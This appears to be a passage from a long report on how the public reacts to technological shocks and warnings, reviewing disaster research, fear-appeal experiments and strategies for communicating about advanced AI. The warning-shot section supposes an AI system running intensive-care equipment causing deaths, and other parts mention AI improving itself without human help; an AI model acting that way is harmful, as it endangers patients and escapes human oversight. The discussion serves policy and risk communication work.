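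Many disaster researchers think officials misjudge the public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) observe that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. They propose that elites, the people with power and authority, can also be involved, by fearing that the public will panic, by causing panic, or by panicking themselves.

Fear of public panic is easy to document, and influenced British planning for the V-2. In the interviews for *Whose crisis?*, a study of pandemic flu, every group of participants worried that the public would panic, although some of the behaviour they expected had not occurred in the 2009 pandemic. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that stewards at public events use code words to tell one another about a fire so that the crowd will not understand.

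Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006), in *Metaphors Matter*, warn that fear of public panic can lead officials to delay warnings and withhold information that people need. They also describe how officials and the media see panic in ordinary behaviour, such as looking for news or leaving an area that the authorities consider safe. The chapter on Saturday 31 March in *Three Mile Island* is titled "You're Causing a Panic!", which suggests that something like this may have happened in Pennsylvania. The consultants Sandman and Lanard (2003) call officials' own reaction "panic panic". They add that officials are right to expect criticism if they frighten people, so keeping quiet can be a sensible way to protect their careers even when it is bad for the public.

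There is less evidence that elites cause panic. Conflicting official statements probably made more people leave the Three Mile Island area, but people left as a precaution rather than in panic.

The claim that elites themselves panic fits Sputnik best, since Washington seems to have been more alarmed than the rest of the country in 1957. But "elite alarm" would be a fairer name, because the senators who demanded hearings did not flee or harm themselves, and some gained by their alarm. Researchers who use a strict definition of panic to defend the public should apply the same definition to politicians.

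Elites also react differently from one another. Eisenhower was calm about Sputnik, but Lyndon Johnson was not. The atomic scientists set out to frighten people, and in September 2026 the heads of the AI companies gave warnings that the president dismissed. The theory that officials hide danger because they fear the public does not fit these cases.

The supporting research is thin. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Tierney and colleagues studied how three newspapers covered the two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. They show how reporters compared the city to a riot and then to a war zone, but they call their observations preliminary. Newspaper articles are also weak evidence of why an official gave a particular order.

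*The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reviews research on how such beliefs affect police, fire and ambulance crews. Of the 21 sources it included, 13 were theoretical. Only one study had tested whether people who believe in myths such as mass panic prefer different ways of responding, and it found a link between what people expected of crowds and how they wanted to manage them. No study had examined whether responders without these beliefs act differently in a real emergency. The review still concludes that the myths have a significant influence, which is plausible, but mostly because many people have argued for it from individual cases.

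Critics also object that some of what disaster researchers call myth is true. Quarantelli, who did much to discredit the idea of mass panic, found massive looting on the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and criminologists have since found evidence of it in New Orleans after Katrina. Looting is not panic, but these findings suggest that officials' fears are not always baseless.

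### The shocks nobody remembers

All seven cases are famous because they were shocks, so the list leaves out surprises that the public ignored. This is the most serious limit on any comparison between them.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, drew a much smaller public reaction than ChatGPT. Miyazaki and colleagues' counts work out at roughly 7,000 tweets a month about GPT-3 and about 440,000 about ChatGPT, some 60 times as many. The muted response to GPT-3 suggests that a machine's ability to write was not enough to make the public react and that people also needed an easy way to try it, which a study of ChatGPT alone could miss.

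Two other cases followed similar events that drew less attention. Americans mostly ignored the Soviet missile announced weeks before Sputnik, although the missile was the real danger. Most of the public also forgot or never noticed the two lambs that the Roslin Institute had cloned before Dolly. In each pair, much of the important news came with the earlier event, but the later one was easier to picture or try. This difference is a promising clue to what makes the public react, but three pairs chosen in hindsight are weak evidence.

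There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the predictors. Seven predictors that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only eight rows. In both AI cases, for instance, people could use the technology themselves, private companies owned it and many jobs were at stake, so the cases cannot show which of these mattered.

Most of the polls are American, and even *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke, 2003) says only that panic is rare "at least in the United States". Studies of air raids on Britain, Germany and Japan suggest that it is rare elsewhere too. There is much less evidence on denial and adaptation from outside the United States.

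Pollsters also asked different questions about each event. They asked whether Americans approved of the atomic bombing, whether Sputnik had hurt US prestige, whether nuclear plants were safe, whether cloning was wrong, and whether AI made people more concerned than excited. If a poll in October 1957 had asked, "How concerned are you that Soviet missiles could threaten human survival?", the public might have looked as worried about Sputnik as it later did about AI.

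### How much confidence each predictor deserves

The evidence is strongest that closeness to the event predicts fear and precautionary flight, because it comes from comparing people within a single event, which avoids most of the problems of comparing 1944 with 2026. The next strongest predictor is having something useful to do. This helps explain why frightened people in Pennsylvania acted and why Americans who accepted the danger of the bomb mostly avoided thinking about it, although a general lack of interest in public affairs explains some of that avoidance.

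Contradictory statements probably make people more cautious when they are already afraid, but there is little sign that they matter otherwise. Trust and first-hand use seem to affect what people will accept over the following years. The evidence for trust comes mainly from one reactor and the evidence for use from one technology, so either effect could be different next time. Economic stake and familiar categories help explain what issue makers want and which images they use, but no one could have used either to forecast the public's reaction.

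Lasting adaptation may also depend on whether the new technology, or a proposed response to it, is ready to use, which the seven predictors leave out. Millions of people adopted ChatGPT because it helped them with ordinary tasks, even though they remained nervous about AI. Governments acted quickly after Sputnik partly because engineers already had proposals, and after Dolly partly because opponents of cloning did. But a ready plan is not always enough, as the atomic scientists found in 1946.

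## Whether advance warning changes the reaction

British officials planning for the V-2 disagreed about whether advance warning would calm Londoners or frighten them. No one could settle the question by comparing how Londoners reacted with and without a warning.

Researchers have since made comparisons of this kind for other dangers. They have studied how people respond to disaster warnings and false alarms, and have run many experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health. Since 2024 a few experiments have tested warnings about AI. All this evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers warned one group about a technological shock, left another unwarned, and observed both as it happened.

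### How people respond to disaster warnings

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) is a review, written for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, of more than 200 studies on warnings. It found that people's response to a warning depended heavily on how officials worded and distributed it, who issued it, and whether it was consistent, credible and accurate. The response also varied with people's age, gender and earlier experience.

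People who hear a warning often check it before they act, by looking for more information, asking family and neighbours, and watching what others are doing. Disaster researchers call this *milling*. Many of the callers during Orson Welles's broadcast were doing it. Milling uses up time when a danger is minutes away, but it can save people from acting on a mistake. It works badly when official sources disagree, as they did near Three Mile Island.

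People will presumably check warnings about AI too, but they will have less to check them against. Someone who hears a flood warning can look at the river, remember the last flood and see the neighbours loading their cars. If the warning is about a future AI system, they can mostly just compare experts' opinions, and they see no sign of alarm in the people around them, who are still using chatbots. Disaster warnings also tend to come minutes, hours or days ahead, while a warning about AI may come years ahead, so research on how quickly people act on them is of little use here.

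### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent out a real alert during a missile drill, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. People across the state received a warning by mobile phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way, with an instruction to take shelter and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Tension between the United States and North Korea was high, so an attack was believable. People had perhaps 20 minutes to act, according to the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons*. The correction came after 38 minutes, by which time a real missile would probably have landed.

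*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) analysed people's accounts of that morning. People looked for more information and for other signs of an attack, and noticed others doing the same. Some were fatalistic, as some Londoners had been about the V-2. This kind of analysis shows the range of reactions better than how common each one was.

Press reports describe more dramatic scenes. *Ballistic Missile Threat Inbound. This Is Not a Drill* quotes a state legislator who sat in the bathtub with his children and prayed, and a New York Times report of people flocking to shelters and crowding the highways. These people were frightened, but they were following the instruction to take shelter. Praying in a bathtub did not meet the strict definition of panic, though dangerous driving on those highways might have.

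Another group of researchers measured distress by analysing 1.2 million tweets that 14,830 people in Hawaii posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reports their conclusion that false alarms make many people anxious and that the fear can persist. The earlier tweets are valuable because they show how anxious people sounded before the alert. But anxious tweets are not enough to diagnose anyone, and 18 days is too short to establish lasting harm. The researchers mentioned post-traumatic stress disorder only as a possibility that other studies had raised. DeYoung and colleagues also found lingering symptoms associated with traumatic stress in people's own accounts, so both kinds of evidence suggest that some people's distress outlasted the 38 minutes.

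Sarah DeYoung, who led the study of people's accounts, said in UGA's *Don’t panic* that disaster research has generally not found that people ignore the next warning after a false alarm, a common worry among officials. But her respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. They also wanted to hear a warning through several channels before believing it. Their answers suggest that a false alarm can damage trust in one kind of warning more than in another, though people may not react to the next alert as they expect to.

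The missile alert is probably the better comparison for AI, because Hawaii has long experience of tsunamis and none of missile attacks. However, everyone in Hawaii knew by a quarter to nine that the alert was false, and few warnings about AI are settled so clearly. Dario Amodei gave a timeline of "as little as" six months in his September 2026 warning, so nobody will be able to show that he was wrong even if nothing has happened by March 2027. Researchers cannot use studies of false alarms to predict how people will treat a warning that stays open for years.

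### Experiments with frightening messages

Psychologists call a message that tries to scare people into doing something a *fear appeal*. In a typical experiment, one group sees a strong warning, for example about tetanus, and a comparison group sees a milder one or none. The researchers then compare the groups' attitudes, their intentions and sometimes their behaviour. To combine many such experiments in a meta-analysis, they express each result as a standardised difference:

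d = (average of the warned group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of *d* = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the warned group would score higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. The messages worked better when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience personally, and when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

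Only 71 of the 248 studies in the meta-analysis measured fear. The meta-analysis therefore measures the effect of frightening content, and it cannot show that people changed their minds because they were afraid.

The effect of a warning also depends on efficacy, people's belief that they can do something about the threat. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) concluded that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with strong efficacy messages, and produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject, when the efficacy message was weak. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that efficacy messages help, but that fear appeals without them still had a positive average effect. Both results can be true, since a message may persuade most people a little and make others defensive.

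Efficacy includes *response efficacy*, the belief that an action works (for instance, that a vaccine prevents tetanus), and *self-efficacy*, the belief that one can carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more influence when they included a statement that the recommended action worked, but telling people they could do it made no detectable difference.

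Bigsby and Albarracín also collected the results of earlier reviews, which do not all agree with theirs.

| Earlier meta-analysis | What the researchers examined | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Statements that the action works | 0.26 for behaviour, 0.34 for intentions |
| Witte and Allen | Statements that people can do it | 0.25 for behaviour, 0.35 for intentions |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Strong fear appeals with either kind of statement, against weak fear appeals | 0.43 |
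| Sheeran and colleagues | Raising only the belief that the action works | 0.38 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Raising both beliefs | 0.98 |

The two kinds of statement look equally useful in Witte and Allen's figures, but many messages contain both, so the effect measured for either kind may come from the other. The figures from Paschal Sheeran and colleagues come from only seven or eight comparisons each, and not all of those were fear appeals. Sheeran and colleagues also counted experiments that had strengthened people's beliefs, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín counted what the messages contained. Confidence in one's own ability may matter a good deal even if a sentence in a leaflet rarely creates it.

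Evidence on behaviour is thinner than evidence on attitudes. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two colleagues found no reliable effect of fear appeals on behaviour in eight comparisons (*d* = 0.11), but a clear effect in six where efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). In *Threatening communication* (2012), Peters recommends using threats only when a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

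Most of this research concerns dangers that a person can reduce by doing something known to work, such as getting vaccinated against tetanus. Someone frightened of advanced AI can at most write to a politician or sign a petition, with no assurance that this will help. The atomic scientists had the same difficulty in 1946. If the health experiments are any guide, warnings about AI should change attitudes somewhat and behaviour less. The average of 0.29 is probably too high for AI warnings, because it includes many messages that offered a remedy.

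### Existential risk and concern about present harms

In debates about AI, *existential risk* means the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad. Some critics argue that warnings of this risk distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, balanced for gender and ideology.

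Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group.

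| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the three results with an asterisk are statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. The headlines made people believe more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people believe more strongly that AI could cause immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it.

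The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no similar fall in Study 3, which was larger. The 95 percent confidence interval for Study 3, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

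These experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger of AI does not make people care less about another. But they measured ratings after a handful of headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Governments and newspapers could also be distracted even if readers are not, because a parliamentary committee, for example, has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that it remains an open question whether attention to one danger draws funding, regulation and the political agenda away from another.

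### Telling people that powerful AI is near

If closer dangers frighten people more, people told that powerful AI will arrive soon should worry more than people told it is decades away. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a given year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no date.

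Taken together, the three messages raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 message significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it was more believable.

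That explanation is plausible, because many people do not expect such AI soon. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that the Swedish public considered transformative AI unlikely. But the result being statistically significant for 2060 and not for 2026 does not prove that the later date worried people more. Each group had only about 600 people, so small differences could easily be due to chance. People may also have found arrival within two years more far-fetched in early 2024 than they would after another two years of progress.

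People can't check how soon powerful AI will arrive the way families could check their distance from Three Mile Island on a map. Any date is only a forecast, and someone who reads that powerful AI will arrive in 2026 may simply doubt the experts.

A larger experiment did find an effect on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned people to read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, or nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced statement raised it by 4, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

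The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. Menon and Zhang gave people a date, whereas the pessimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment warned of the danger and also promised policies to protect workers. The fear-appeal research implies that adding a remedy should strengthen the effect, although Battiston and colleagues did not test the promise separately. They also asked whether politicians should intervene, which is easier to agree with than a particular tax or benefit, and found that greater demand for intervention did not consistently lead to support for specific policies.

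Battiston and colleagues then offered people petitions on the website Change.org. Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered people's stated willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. Overall, the statements made people less willing to take part. People can agree that somebody should act without doing anything themselves, as many Americans did when they left the atomic bomb to the government.

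These results are about jobs, and most people know of somebody who lost work to a machine. The results apply less well to warnings of unprecedented catastrophes.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe persuade people

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections and asked him questions. They asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster if its development went largely unimpeded.

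The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent among the 89 people who completed both surveys, though most of them (61 percent) did not change their estimate. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

This suggests that an hour of argument can persuade newcomers, but it is weak evidence about the public. People had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half the audience did not complete both surveys. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later to see whether the new opinions had lasted.

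Most people will never go to such a talk, so campaigners also want to know which short messages attract attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

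This method ranks messages but does not measure their effects, so the top message may not lead anybody to act, and the bottom one may still persuade some people. Individual wordings also affected the results, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations, and their results support the strategy they argue for, which is to talk about jobs and children.

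They attribute the poor result for existential risk partly to *terror management theory*, the idea that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of the theory's predictions on a set of fear appeals, 89 of which mentioned death, and found support for none of the predictions. Those predictions concerned self-esteem and delayed effects, so the theory could still be right about AI. But there are simpler explanations. A child becoming attached to a chatbot is easier for a parent to imagine than an existential catastrophe, and easier to do something about right away.

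People may support rules against a catastrophe even if they don't fear one. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The measures included government testing of AI systems, reports on worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis. A frightening message can add little support for a rule that people already want. It might still make them care more about the rule when they vote, but none of these experiments followed people to an election.

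## What follows for communication about advanced AI

### Why another surprise is likely

The people who build advanced AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030. Of the staff who answered, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, while only 5 percent of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

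The two groups are not strictly comparable. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, while the 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel. Members of the public could say they didn't know, and the researchers excluded those answers. Opinion was also moving, and when the polling firm asked another 7,613 adults in late September, 44 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These problems are too small to explain the 52-point gap, but the staff could still be wrong, since people who join an AI company tend to believe in AI.

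Events since the survey support the staff's view. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, made with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Few results have a better claim to Nobel level, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the internal debates. In the replies she quotes, the companies did not dispute that such models exist.

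Most of the public therefore lacks warning, because specialists expect things that most people do not and companies keep some of what already exists secret. The next surprise could also be a welcome one, such as a cure.

People who want to prepare the public have proposed four strategies: releasing AI gradually, warning early, avoiding alarm, and planning for the day after an event.

### Releasing AI gradually

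OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases a series of steadily stronger systems instead of developing a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. The company argues that people and institutions need to live with AI to understand it, and that mistakes do less damage while the systems are still weak.

The Anthropic surveys partly support this. Staff and public largely agreed about what AI could already do, and the public presumably learned much of this from products it had used or heard about. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65 percent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Users had noticed drawbacks too. About half said they sometimes felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts with chatbots, and 22 percent had felt manipulated.

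But people do not seem to learn where AI is heading by using today's AI. The same adults who roughly agreed with Anthropic's staff about the present disagreed sharply with them about 2030. Using AI has not reassured people either, since 64 percent told Rainie and Anderson that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

A defender of gradual release could reply that it is meant to prevent shocks, and can do so without making anyone like AI. American concern about AI levelled off after 2023, while the models improved enormously. This is consistent with people adjusting step by step, although they may not have noticed how much the models had improved.

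The strategy has a more serious weakness if companies stop releasing their best models. Mills reports that people inside both companies have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use. Companies could publish demonstrations and outside test results instead, but few people may notice a model they cannot easily try, as happened with GPT-3.

### Warning early

In June 2026 Anthropic warned of *recursive self-improvement*, AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself* says this is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". As evidence, the company reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare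 for a coordinated slowdown. The case for such warnings is that laws, inspections and agreements between rivals take years to arrange.

Many people doubted Anthropic's motives. The Chinese journalist 龙, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, reports that critics called the warning marketing, or an attempt to press regulators to hold back competitors. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more generous. He said an AI company contains marketers and lawyers, researchers eager to build the next model, and people sincerely worried about the future. Even so, a company has trouble sounding sincere about a danger it is working toward. In November the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement criticising the company for pursuing what it had warned about.

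Early warnings have a poor record of changing public opinion. Most Americans remained unworried in 1946 despite the atomic scientists' warnings, and Americans were no more likely to expect harm from AI in their own lives after the company leaders' appeal of September 2026 than before it. Both warnings gave ordinary people little to do in response.

However, a warning can be useful even if most of the public ignores it. Legislators, emergency planners and company boards need the extra time most, and they can act on a forecast before voters take an interest. A public warning also goes on record, so the people responsible cannot later say that nobody could have known.

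### Avoiding alarm

Others in the industry would rather calm the public. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* describes technology leaders in August 2026 trying to ease fears about jobs, the most common worry. There are good reasons for restraint, since fear can itself do harm, as it did near Three Mile Island, and a false alarm may make people take the next warning less seriously.

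The cases give little support for silence or blanket reassurance. Official secrecy about the V-2 left Londoners to rely on rumour. Near Three Mile Island, early assurances that soon proved wrong contributed to years of distrust.

Reassurance about AI would also fail to address what people are asking for. Labow reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People can want this without being alarmed.

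Reassurance is worth giving when it is true and someone independent can check it. Eisenhower is the best example for defenders of restraint. His calm about Sputnik was justified, but it was unconvincing because he kept his evidence secret. An AI company that called an unreleased model safe would have the same problem unless it let outsiders examine the model.

### Planning for the day after

The fourth strategy is to decide in advance who will speak after an event, what they will tell people to do, and which new rules to propose. The confusion near Three Mile Island supports having such a plan, and the quick official responses to Sputnik and Dolly support having proposals ready.

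Nobody can plan for the details of an event they do not foresee, but some preparations would help in almost any AI emergency. A government could decide in advance which agency speaks first, how independent experts get access to a company's records, and how to reach people if the internet is down. A slowdown in AI development would need still more preparation. Anthropic conceded in its June essay that companies can hide the training of a model more easily than governments can hide missile silos, so any agreement would need a method of checking compliance to be worked out beforehand.

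A harder objection is that whoever has a plan ready after a shock may get their way, even if the plan is bad. After Sputnik, for example, fear of a missile gap that did not exist drove up military spending. The remedy is to publish plans early, so that opponents can criticise them while nobody is in a hurry.

### Birkland's theory of focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a shock, such as a disaster, that draws attention to a problem. In his account, officials' awareness of a problem, experts' proposed solutions and the political mood usually develop separately. Major change becomes possible in the short periods when all three come together, which he called windows of opportunity. A disaster doesn't by itself supply a solution or a majority in favour of one.

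Thomas Birkland defined the idea of a focusing event precisely enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition. A *potential focusing event* is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a particular place or group. Policy-makers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

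Three Mile Island fits this definition well. An accident inside an AI company might not, because staff would know first and could spend weeks deciding how to describe it. The British AI Security Institute published its investigation of the July 2026 attack in October, three months after the test.

Attention to an event often fails to change policy. School shootings in the United States get a lot of attention but seldom change the law, because rival groups promote competing accounts of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues list several things that make an event more influential, including its severity, how people frame it, and how suddenly it happens. Suddenness also means that those responsible can present a failure as bad luck, though this excuse is weaker when warnings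 are already on record.

DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that windows tend to open as people accumulate experience of the same problem, rather than after a single event. If this holds for AI, a string of modest incidents that investigators explain well may be more likely to open a window than one spectacular incident.

A new law does not prove that anyone has learned the right lesson, because many such laws merely give more money to existing programmes. In a paper for a 2018 workshop, Birkland says the idea that a disaster makes a problem clearer and so speeds up the right policy is appealing but needs careful examination.

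AI could also become a political priority without a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, yet it profoundly affected what Congress and the press discussed. Steady job losses from AI might have a similar effect.

### The debate on AI warning shots

In debates on AI, a *warning shot* is a harmful or frightening event, short of catastrophe, that might lead people to act. Some people who work on AI policy expect governments to take extreme risks seriously only after one. Others, including some who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, think it is reckless to wait for an event that may never come or may have no effect.

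Sceptics of this kind have listed conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. It must come early enough for people to respond, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must be able to see that AI caused it, and it must turn them against further development. Someone must also have a workable response ready.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Sputnik was sudden and surprising, and nobody doubted who had launched it, but the United States responded by building more rockets. Governments could respond the same way to an alarming AI system built by a rival country. If criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, companies would offer more AI to defend it. A pandemic started with AI's help would be vivid enough, but investigators might never establish AI's part in it, just as they still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. Doctors would probably also be using AI to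 develop the vaccine.

Another argument is that people will misread a warning shot unless they already understand the danger. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care equipment causes deaths in a dozen hospitals. Reporters might at first blame a power cut in one city and a faulty update in another, and each hospital's lawyers would have their own explanation. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have stopped following the story. People can also make the opposite mistake, as when they blamed AI for the November outages without evidence.

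Wanting an event to surprise people is compatible with wanting the public to be prepared for it. People who live near a volcano, for example, know what an eruption would mean and can still be surprised by one.

The historical cases support preparation, but they less clearly support the claim that the whole public must be educated first. Congress was able to create NASA when few Americans understood what a satellite was, because a fairly small number of officials, engineers and legislators had plans. Public understanding may matter more when a policy requires people to give something up, such as a useful product.

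International agreements seem to need even more groundwork. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. They could do so because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts to draft the treaties and members on both sides of the Cold War. The Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same top severity rating, led only to a non-binding plan. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. By then they had been negotiating for years, and substitutes were on the way. AI has no international agency with standing comparable to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

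Some campaigners also object to hoping for a warning shot, since it means hoping that people get hurt. People can prepare for such an event without wishing for it, and most of the preparation would be worthwhile even if the event never happened.

### What to say, and who should say it

The table grades advice by how well the evidence supports using it for AI. "High" means many studies and cases agree. "Medium" means good evidence from other dangers, or limited evidence on AI itself. "Low" means the advice rests mainly on analogy.

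| When | Advice | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Attach a specific, useful action to every warning | Experiments, mostly on health | Medium |
| Before | Discuss catastrophic risks openly, without fear of distracting people from present harms | Three experiments with headlines about AI | Medium |
| Before | Agree who will speak, and publish draft plans | Three Mile Island, Sputnik, Dolly | Medium |
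| Before | Explain what kinds of incident would be serious, and why | Argument about warning shots | Low |
| During | Do not withhold news for fear of mass panic | Disaster research and all seven cases | High |
| During | Give consistent facts and clear instructions | More than 200 studies of disaster warnings | Medium |
| During | Say that the cause is unknown until someone has checked | Three Mile Island, the 2026 outages | Low |
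| After | Publish the findings, including officials' own mistakes | Lasting distrust near Three Mile Island | Low |
| After | Put forward a prepared proposal while attention lasts | Focusing-event research | Medium |

People who warn of an event should suggest actions that suit their audience. A hospital can practise working without its computers, and a legislator can draft a rule on reporting incidents. Most members of the public can do much less, and a speaker should admit this instead of inventing a task for them. Forecasters should also say what they expect to see, not only when they expect it. People can later check the claim that "within two years, a model may be able to run a research project without human help", but not the claim that "AI may soon be out of control".

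In the first hours of an event, people need to know what has happened, what they should do and when they will hear more. A first statement could read: "Since noon, hospitals in three states have been unable to open patient records. We do not know the cause. Emergency departments are open and working on paper, so please come in if you need care. We will speak again at four o'clock." This leaves open whether AI was involved. Officials should speak at four o'clock even if they have learned nothing new, because people who hear nothing will look for information elsewhere.

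Choosing who should speak is harder. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 percent, still less than half, trusted independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. But the question was about who should make decisions, and people who don't trust a company to make them might still believe its engineer's explanation of a fault.

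The company's engineers will usually know the most at first, so they should hand over facts and records quickly. Independent experts should explain them, and the ordinary emergency authorities should tell people what to do. In the United States, where trust in the government's handling of AI differs by party, a career official would probably be a better spokesperson than a politician. This division of labour is a judgement based on the surveys and Three Mile Island, and nobody has tested it in an AI emergency.

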